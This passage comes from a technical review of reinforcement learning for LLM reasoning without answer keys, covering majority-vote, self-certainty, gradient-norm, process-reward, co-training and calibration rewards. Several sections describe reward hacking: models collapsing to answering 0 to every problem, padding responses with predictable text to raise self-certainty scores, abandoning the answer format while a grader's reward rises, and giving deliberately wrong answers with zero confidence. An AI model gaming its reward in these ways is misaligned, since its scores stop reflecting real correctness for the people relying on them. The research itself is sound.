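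Greater agreement didn't mean greater accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an average of 89% of the full-size model's responses gave the majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But the full-size model's majority answer was right slightly less often, 48% of the time compared with 52%. Even when at least 80% of its responses agreed, their shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Some of this agreement came from the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and the full-size model's from 46% to 39%. Both drops are uncertain with so few questions, but both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever text it contained. An agreement reward that compares letters would reinforce this bias. Shuffling the options separately for each response and comparing the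 content of the chosen options should reduce it.

These findings are limited because the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the experiment with recorded versions, on 48 questions with 20 responses each. The full-size model's responses again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, this time with both models equally accurate, but the difference in how well agreement predicted correctness was too small to be conclusive. Ding didn't include models trained to reason at length, and the answer key may be wrong for some GPQA questions.

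In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to examine why wrong answers agree. They estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent responses with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong votes on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. It reproduced nearly all the agreement for five open-weight models that they sampled themselves. A model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question is therefore enough to explain most wrong agreement, and a second vote would usually pick the same answer. Differences between the participants' prompts may explain the rest of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data.

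### A higher average, with most problems worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single response with a vote over 64 responses on each GPQA-Diamond question. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

This is possible because voting raises accuracy more when the right answer leads than it lowers accuracy when a wrong answer leads. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.4, a vote over many samples will nearly always be wrong, so accuracy on that question falls by about 30 points. If the right answer leads with 0.4, accuracy rises by about 60 points, enough to offset two questions of the first kind.

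Strong agreement didn't reliably identify which questions to answer by majority vote. When at least three quarters of Qwen's responses agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half of its responses agreed. The Llama result is weak evidence because the model's single responses were barely more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing.

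Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement fails to mark correct answers. Althoubi proposes that reasoning causes this failure by concentrating errors, but that can't explain Bahuguna's result, because neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model. Tempting wrong options could cause the failure with or without long reasoning, and GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible.

### How well a majority reward separates responses

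None of these four studies trained a model on agreement. However, one can work out how well a majority reward separates right from wrong responses to the same question. If the majority answer is right, every correct response earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0, so the AUROC is 1. If it is wrong, every correct response earns 0. A share *q* of the incorrect responses earn 1 and the rest tie with the correct ones, so the AUROC is (1 − *q*)/2. If the majority is right on a share *M* of the questions that have both correct and incorrect responses, the average is

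$$M + (1-M)\,\frac{1-q}{2}$$

where *q* is now the average over the questions with a wrong majority. With *M* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, the result is 0.85, much better than the 0.61 that Zhou and colleagues measured for self-certainty. On hard multiple-choice questions, the advantage disappears. Bahuguna's figures for Qwen imply an *M* of about 0.38. With three wrong options, *q* must be at least a third, so the average can't exceed about 0.59. If two thirds of the errors fell on the winning option, it would be 0.48, slightly worse than chance. This may be why TTRL gained so little on GPQA.

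Concentrated errors also make the "lucky hits" behind the 92% reward accuracy that Zuo and colleagues reported early in TTRL training less common. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 and found that only 61.4% of rewards were correct over the training they measured. Training itself makes answers more alike, so the starting model's errors may not explain the whole difference.

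If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, every sample gets the same reward, so a majority reward can neither reinforce the error nor correct it, unless training on other questions changes the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model's most probable response was wrong and 15 further samples all agreed with it. On a set of science questions, other errors became much rarer in larger models, but these errors did not.

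### Gains and losses during training

Bahuguna's result may also indicate what longer training would do. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues implies that a single response would end up about as accurate as a vote over many responses is now. If training acted on each GPQA question separately, average accuracy would rise slightly, but accuracy on most questions would fall.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they tracked individual problems during TTRL. Across three models, the model could already solve 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. On another 21.6%, it began with some success and then got worse. It learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. These figures understate the gains, because a problem that went from usually right to always right counts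 in the first group.

The damage depended heavily on the starting model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%. Accuracy rarely recovered on problems where it had fallen, which suggests that TTRL's repeated votes seldom correct a wrong majority.

Someone without an answer key can't tell which problems are getting worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that identifying a wrong majority generally requires outside information.

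## Adding a second signal

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) explains why a KL penalty works poorly with a majority reward as a defence against a model that gives the same answer to everything. The penalty, which penalises departures from the starting model, adds up over all the tokens of a response, but the reward depends only on the final answer. A model that changes only the last three tokens of a 600-token response is penalised for just those three changes and still gets the full reward. This fits the response that correctly works out 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gives 0 as its answer.

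Several groups have instead added a second signal, still without an answer key. *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (2025) measures how closely a reward follows the model's own answers and finds that rewarding wrong responses does more harm than failing to reward right ones. A second signal should therefore help most if it can reject wrong answers that the model favours. Accuracy that holds until the end of a run is weaker evidence that the signal helps, since training with only a majority-vote reward has lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing.

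### Votes combined with self-certainty

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines a vote over groups of matching answers with the self-certainty of each response.

The two parts have very different scales, so Joarder and colleagues normalize each one separately before adding them. Suppose two responses with the majority answer have self-certainties of 17 and 18, and two with other answers have 17 and 20. Adding 1 for the majority answer gives raw totals of 18, 19, 17 and 20, so a minority answer scores highest. Normalizing first gives 0.18, 1.00, −1.82 and 0.63, so the more certain of the two majority responses scores highest. *GDPO* introduced the technique and showed that, without it, GRPO can turn different combinations of rewards into identical advantages. A further penalty, KL-Cov, applies to the low-entropy tokens that cause a disproportionate share of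 the fall in entropy.

Joarder and colleagues report more stable training than with earlier label-free methods, and accuracy close to that of training with verified rewards, in both mathematics and code. But a model that confidently answers 0 to every problem would earn both rewards, because its answer always matches the majority and its self-certainty is high. If the method prevents this failure, KL-Cov is probably the reason, since neither reward uses information from outside the model.

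### Rewarding unusual reasoning

EVOL-RL, from Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for novelty. An embedding model turns the reasoning in each response into a vector, and responses whose vectors differ from the others get a higher novelty score *ũ*, between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if the answer matches the majority}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u & \text{if it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if there is no usable answer}\end{cases}$$

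The least novel majority response earns 0.5 and the most novel minority response earns −0.5, so every majority response earns more than any minority response. The control was TTRL on the same problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent.

| Training problems | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
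| MATH | TTRL | 12.1 / 23.2 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 |
| MATH | EVOL-RL | 20.7 / 47.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2024 | TTRL | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 79.6 / 93.6 |

For the last row, the paper's abstract gives slightly lower AIME 2025 scores, 16.4 and 37.9. After training with TTRL on AIME 2024, the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems were equal. It solved five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25, which is the extreme case of sharpening. EVOL-RL avoided this in the same experiment, so it did preserve variety. But it also adds an entropy bonus and a looser upper limit on clipping, so the comparison with TTRL doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

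A novelty reward doesn't measure whether an answer is right. If every response to a problem ends in 0, a plain majority reward has no further effect, but EVOL-RL's rewards still range from 0.5 to 1, so the model learns to reach 0 in different ways. Zhou, Liang and colleagues prove that the best policy under a novelty-augmented objective spreads its probability over all the correct ways of reasoning. But in training without an answer key, the majority answer is treated as correct, so the result supports variety in the reasoning but not the correctness of the answer.

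In *RESTRAIN*, Yu et al. (2026) count every answer in proportion to its frequency, rather than only the most common one, and penalize all responses when agreement is low. They report that pass@1 on AIME 2025 rose by up to 140.7%, a relative gain that would take a model from 5% to 12%. The penalty guards against weak majorities, but it would not apply to a wrong answer that most responses share.

### Comparing confidence in ten places

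Lu and colleagues' Intuitor runs ended at zero accuracy on two models. Their own method, selective internal feedback (SIF), still uses self-certainty but doesn't average it over the whole response. SIF sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within each of ten windows along this ranking. It excludes responses that are too short and compares the rest with others to the same problem. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses, and 0 otherwise.

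They trained three models on MATH and compared SIF's last checkpoint with the best checkpoint of each rival, which favours the rivals. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SIF raised average accuracy over 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor, 35.6% for TTRL and 36.1% for training with the answer key. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SIF gained only 1.5 points and scored below TTRL.

SIF clearly slowed the decline. Between the middle and the end of one comparison, accuracy on the training problems fell from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor and from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF. Accuracy with SIF might have kept falling in a longer run. Lu and colleagues also trained on unlabelled benchmark questions for 80 steps, and accuracy stayed above its starting level on all seven benchmarks. This result is less informative, because even a plain majority reward tends to be stable on small sets of test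 questions.

Turning self-certainty into a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't by itself explain the benefit. When Lu and colleagues gave a 1 to the two most certain responses in each group, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. Discarding responses at random didn't prevent Intuitor's collapse either. Excluding responses under 550 tokens helped a little.

Comparing responses in ten windows uses the same information as the average, and a model can still exploit it by padding. If the model adds text that is more predictable than anything else in its response, the added tokens go to the top of the ranking and push the others down. This raises the first nine windows and leaves the last one unchanged, so the padded response scores higher than the original in nine of the ten windows.

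### The size of the gradient

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, replace confidence with a different measurement of the same model. Their method, VIGOR, asks how strongly the parameters would have to respond if the model trained on its own response. For a response of *T* tokens, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sqrt{T}\;\Big\|\nabla_\theta\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\Big\|_2$$

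A small gradient means that the response already fits the model well. The factor √*T* corrects for length. The gradient's uncorrected size fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to about 90 for responses of 1,000, because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. Multiplying by √*T* brings both to about 2,850. When Wen and colleagues omitted the correction, responses from Qwen2.5-3B kept getting longer, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.08%. GRPO receives only the rank of each response within its group.

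The controls used Intuitor or the answer key as the reward, with the same settings. After 156 training steps on MATH, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 59.1% on three mathematics benchmarks with VIGOR, 57.1% with Intuitor and 59.2% with the key. After 66 steps, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% with VIGOR, 66.5% with Intuitor and 67.1% with the key. In a 198-step run on the 7B model, accuracy gradually fell with Intuitor but not with VIGOR.

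Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy by rank among responses to the same problem, which is what matters for GRPO. At step 10, the best-ranked of eight responses was right 70.5% of the time and the worst-ranked 52.7%. At step 20, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%. The gradient therefore carries some information about correctness, but the gap between the best and worst ranks halved in ten steps. Most of the change came from the lowest ranks, as would happen if the score mainly ranked broken responses low and the model soon stopped writing them.

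Lu and colleagues tested VIGOR independently. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 73.2% midway through training to 65.4% at the end, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct even the best checkpoint averaged 21.6%, three points below the untrained model. These runs suggest that the gradient reward decays more slowly than self-certainty, and that 198 stable steps on one model were too few to rule out decay.

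### A second model that grades the steps

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) first tested how long certainty rewards keep improving accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor's original settings for about six passes through MATH (300 steps) instead of one. With all three rewards, accuracy rose steeply in the first pass and then fell. It fell earliest with token entropy, next with average log-probability and last with self-certainty. The models trained on entropy repeated themselves, while the one trained on self-certainty added unrelated questions to the end of its answers.

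The rewards did not reveal this problem. During training, the correlation between average reward and true accuracy was close to zero. On MATH-500, the self-certainty scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily even before training, and training with Intuitor raised the scores of both.

PRISM adds a process reward model, GenPRM, which has 7 billion parameters. It reasons about each paragraph of a response and then estimates the probability that the paragraph is sound. The lowest of these estimates and a verdict on the whole response are combined through their harmonic mean:

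$$r_{\text{PRM}} = \frac{2\,r_{\min}\,r_c}{r_{\min}+r_c}$$

If the weakest paragraph scores 0.3 and the whole response 0.9, the reward is 0.45, so one bad step lowers the reward a lot. PRISM computes separate advantages for this reward and for self-certainty, then adds them with a weight γ on self-certainty. The table gives accuracy in per cent after six passes, on MATH for the 3B model and on DAPO for the 7B model. Minerva contains university-level problems.

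| Reward | 3B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| Answer key | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| GenPRM | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| PRISM | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

This is stronger evidence than a stable run alone, because each signal failed by itself over the same number of steps on the 3B model. Ghimire and colleagues report that PRISM beats Intuitor by an average of 34 points. The lead is about 54 points on the 3B model, where Intuitor had collapsed, and 14 on the 7B model. PRISM's lead over answer-key training on GSM8K is less believable. Wen and colleagues' answer-key run took the same 7B base model to 84.8%, so the 67.9% reported for answer-key training here probably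 reflects formatting or evaluation problems.

When GenPRM was used alone, its reward kept rising while measured accuracy dropped, largely because the model stopped putting its answers in a box. Adding self-certainty kept the model boxing them. GenPRM therefore seems to provide information about correctness, while self-certainty seems to keep the model following the format. A small reward for boxed answers might have worked as well, but Ghimire and colleagues rejected that option because someone would have to specify a format for each task.

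GenPRM is larger than a 3B model and has learned to judge mathematical reasoning, so it may well provide information that the smaller model lacks. The method therefore still relies on supervision, although it doesn't need answers to the training problems. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM can be no better than its grader, and that a model could still learn to write persuasive errors.

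### Models that reward each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once on the same unlabelled problems. Each model samples 12 responses, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's majority answer. Neither model's reward is therefore based on its own majority answer.

They analyse one problem with two possible answers. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the two models' probabilities of giving the right one. Under an ordinary majority reward, whichever answer starts above one half wins. Under Co-RL, both models end up right if

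$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. If one model starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the stronger one corrects the weaker. When the models are strong on different problems, both can improve on all of them.

The theorem also implies that Co-RL can make a model worse. With starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first model would have become reliable alone, but under Co-RL both become reliably wrong. If starting points were spread evenly, Co-RL would raise the share that leads both models to the right answer from a quarter to a half, and the share that leads both to the wrong answer would rise by the same amount. Co-RL therefore helps on average only if the model that is right tends to be more confident than the model that is wrong. Like He's theorem, the analysis treats each problem separately, so it doesn't rule out the models drifting towards giving the same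 answer to every problem.

In the experiments, a Qwen model and a Llama model trained together for two passes through the harder MATH problems. In the Co-RL+ version, one model saw questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded. The table gives average accuracy (%) over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

| Model | No training | TTRL | Co-RL+ | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
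| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 3.0 to 7.9 points. Over the same two passes, TTRL, the control, collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Co-RL stayed stable on both and finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500. However, two passes is short compared with PRISM's six.

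Training two models takes twice as much compute, so Yang, Bian and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and let the two vote together. Pairs trained with Co-RL still beat the separately trained pairs by 2.0 to 3.1 points. The gains were less even for individual models. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.3 points over TTRL on three mathematics benchmarks, while its Llama partner gained ten. But the Llama model's TTRL score on GSM8K was 65.7% with a vote over eight responses, compared with 77.9% for single responses in the main experiment. This suggests that something went wrong in the control.

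There is direct evidence that the second model adds information. Before training, exactly one member of a Qwen–Llama pair was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two sets of samples from the same model. Across 12 training runs, the pairs that agreed less at the end had gained more over TTRL. The partner doesn't need to be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained with Qwen2.5-3B, and 55.8% when an untrained 3B model supplied the rewards throughout, so the weaker model's improvement during training seems to have helped the stronger one.

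### Checking instead of voting

A model can also give itself new information by doing a different, easier task. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Reaching 98 from 3, 4, 6 and 25 takes some searching, but checking the solution 25 × 4 − 6 / 3 takes only three operations. The model judges its own solutions, and its judgments serve as the reward. Reward accuracy dipped during training and then recovered, whereas it ended near zero in the majority-reward runs that collapsed. The outcome depended on the prompt and on whether the model had been instruction-tuned.

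The recovery is encouraging because a check can reject a solution that every sample shares, which a vote can't do. It also shows that a fall in reward accuracy doesn't always mean that collapse has begun. But Countdown is a favourable case, since a short program could check the solutions without error. The sensitivity to the prompt is a warning for harder tasks, because the model writes the verdict. Learning stops if training makes the model accept everything, and GRPO will reinforce any wrong solutions that the model learns to accept more readily than others.

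## Confidence used together with a verified answer

A model's confidence can still guide training when responses are rewarded for matching a known answer, though some methods discourage confidence. Several keep entropy high, whereas certainty rewards would lower it, and one subtracts agreement from the reward. Others ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for how closely that number matches its accuracy.

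### Why entropy falls even with a key

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with verified rewards and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. Accuracy *R* followed entropy *H* closely:

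$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The formula reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*, at zero entropy, so a model that has used up its entropy has little left to gain. But it also gives lower accuracy for higher entropy, so it can't show that keeping entropy up would help. That takes experiments in which the pattern breaks.

The covariance formula for a change in entropy helps explain the fall. In a policy gradient step of size η, the logit of token *v* changes by η *p*(*v*)*A*(*v*), where *A* is the advantage. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives, entropy then changes by about

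$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p(v),\ p(v)A(v)\big)$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first is correct, its advantage is +0.3, each of the others has an advantage of −0.7, and entropy falls by about 0.11η. If one of the 0.1 tokens is correct instead, entropy rises by about 0.04η. Training lowers entropy overall because models already favour the right answer on most of the problems they sometimes solve.

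Cui and colleagues limit updates only for tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low. *Clip-Cov* leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalizes changes in their probabilities. According to the *Recipe* for both methods in verl, an open-source training library, they beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points on Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model gained 14.6 points on AIME 2025, a benchmark too recent for contamination to explain the gain.

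### Favouring uncertain tokens

An older way to keep entropy up is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the training objective and so flattens every next-token distribution a little. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively. It found that entropy was higher at words that connect steps, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checked or corrected itself. It therefore increases the advantage of uncertain tokens:

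$$A'_t = A_t + \min\!\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

Training treats *H*ₜ as a fixed number, so the term doesn't directly flatten the distribution. With α = 0.4 and κ = 2, the term raises the advantage of a token with an entropy of 1.5 from +1 to +1.5 in a correct response and from −1 to −0.5 in an incorrect one. It adds only 0.02 for a token with an entropy of 0.05. The cap keeps the advantage from changing sign. The paper reports higher pass@k, even for very large *k*.

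The reason this works is less clear. The entropy at a position does not depend on which token the model draws there, so under the plain policy gradient the uncapped bonus would cancel out on average. The benefit probably comes from the cap, which strengthens rewards and weakens penalties at uncertain positions, or from GRPO's clipping.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) updates the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched ordinary training with Qwen3-8B and beat it by 11 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-32B. *PEAR* (2025), which uses entropy to control the length of responses, describes high-entropy tokens as determining the direction of the reasoning.

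*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) found less benefit on small models. Updating only such "forking" tokens gave 59.0% on MATH-500, compared with 64.1% for GRPO. In a short run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating about 40 forking tokens per step matched GRPO, but mainly because the model stopped repeating the problem. Token entropy and several other signals were also poor at identifying the steps that mattered, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.66. Fan's models were much smaller than 32 billion parameters, which may explain the disagreement.

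### Why raising and lowering entropy can both help

Some models improved when trained to minimize entropy without an answer key, and some improved when trained with a key while preserving entropy. These results are compatible because the better choice depends on how probable the right answer already is. If a model's most probable answer is usually right, concentrating probability on it quickly raises pass@1. If the right answer is rare, the model has to keep producing it occasionally so that it can be checked against the key and rewarded. The early gains from entropy minimization fit the first case, and preserving entropy matters more in long training on hard problems.

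*Exploration vs Exploitation* questions whether entropy causes good or bad performance. It starts from the covariance formula's prediction, but its measurements didn't match because clipping also changed the entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under random rewards and certain conditions, the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. Entropy can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the model is learning.

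Practical experience supports this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy swung up and down. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. A run with Clip-Cov led early, but its responses then became much too short. The paper recommends reading entropy alongside validation accuracy.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

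Falling entropy also affects calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed further were worse calibrated. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO often makes a model more confident in its incorrect responses than in its correct ones.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to change this. The model reasons, answers, and then states its confidence *q* as a number between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

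$$r = c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. The table shows the model's reward at different levels of stated confidence when its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
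| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The honest statement earns the most. For any true chance *p*, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when *q* = *p*, and the first grows with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right. A scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy is called *proper*.

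The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can also favor wrong answers, because the logarithmic score's penalties have no limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states that confidence would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

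Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have to guess. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten confidence ranges. The other tasks are six benchmarks that the model did not train on.

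| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Answer key | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Answer key, plus a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated calibration error. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for the same reasoning reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that reasoning had an error of 0.09.

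Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. In mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so part of the separation may reflect question difficulty. Voting provides better evidence because it compares answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence beat a plain majority vote, which suggests that stated confidence carries some information about which answer is right.

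The training algorithm can undo the benefits of a proper reward. If all eight responses to a question are right and state confidences between 0.90 and 0.92, their rewards differ by less than 0.004. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn this small difference into a strong push towards higher confidence. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, also warn that reinforcement learning with such rewards worsens calibration in practice, although in theory it should produce calibrated forecasters.

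*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. The model states its confidence at each step, and a proper scoring rule grades each stated confidence against the outcome of the whole attempt.

### Four kinds of error

RLCR scores a confidence number that the model writes down. In November 2026, Fan instead applied the Brier score to the model's sampled answers, treating their distribution as the model's prediction of the correct answer. Fan began by asking which errors ordinary GRPO with true rewards removes.

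Fan divides a model's single-response errors into four layers. The table shows the size of each layer, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500 before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Layer | How to measure it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | gain from lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Hesitant majority | further gain from a vote over 16 responses | 16.5 | 11.1 |
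| Outvoted answer | further gain from a perfect choice among the 16 | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| Missing answer | no correct response among the 16 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Before training, the layers add up to 61.2 points, the gap between the model's 38.8% accuracy and 100%. All of GRPO's improvement came from making the model less random and its majorities stronger. On each of five test sets, the trained model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 was within 1.4 points of the untrained model's accuracy when it always picked its most probable token.

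Fan concludes that GRPO sharpens the most common answer even when it is wrong, much as intrinsic rewards do. The direct evidence of harm is weak, because it comes from a single run in which the share of problems whose correct answer was outvoted rose by 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. On harder competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, consistent with the drops in pass@k that Yue and colleagues had found after RLVR.

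### The agreement term inside pass@1

Fan traces the sharpening to the objective. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and let *a*\* be the correct answer. Then pass@1 is *q*(*a*\*), which one can rewrite as

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac12\Big(2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big) + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The expression in brackets is a Brier score for the whole set of answers, in a form where higher is better. The last term is half the probability that two responses agree, so it doesn't depend on the answer key. It equals half of EMPO's average reward. If the correct answer, "408", has probability 0.7 and three wrong answers have 0.1 each, pass@1 is 0.7, of which 0.44 is the Brier score and 0.26 is the agreement term.

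Any term can be added and subtracted, but Fan proves that this split is the only one, up to a constant, in which one part doesn't depend on the answer key and the other is a proper scoring rule. This matters, for example, when a model can't tell certain problems apart and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. Always answering A gives a pass@1 of 0.70, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives only 0.58, so training for pass@1 favours always answering A. The model then never solves the B problems, however often it tries. With the mixed strategy, it would solve 97% of them within ten attempts, and it could still learn from those successes how the two kinds differ. The Brier score favours the mixed strategy, which scores 0.58 compared with 0.40 for always answering A.

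The harm arises because problems share parameters. On a single problem, GRPO with an answer key weakens a wrong majority. If the right answer has probability 0.15 and a wrong one has 0.50, their advantages are +0.85 and −0.15. Only training on other problems can strengthen the wrong majority. Fan estimates that, depending on the model, a wrong answer is more probable than the right one on between 4% and 22% of the problems the model sometimes solves. Training on the rest tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers.

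### Subtracting agreement from the reward

*Proper Scoring Policy Optimization* (PSPO) removes the agreement term. Each response earns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, minus the share of the *other* responses that give the same answer. Subtracting the usual group mean would bring back some of the agreement term, so the baseline needs a small correction. In the earlier group of eight responses, four answer 12, three give the correct 15, and one gives 9. The table shows the advantages for this group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

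| Final answer | Responses | Answer key | PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | +0.63 | +0.76 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.38 | 0.00 |

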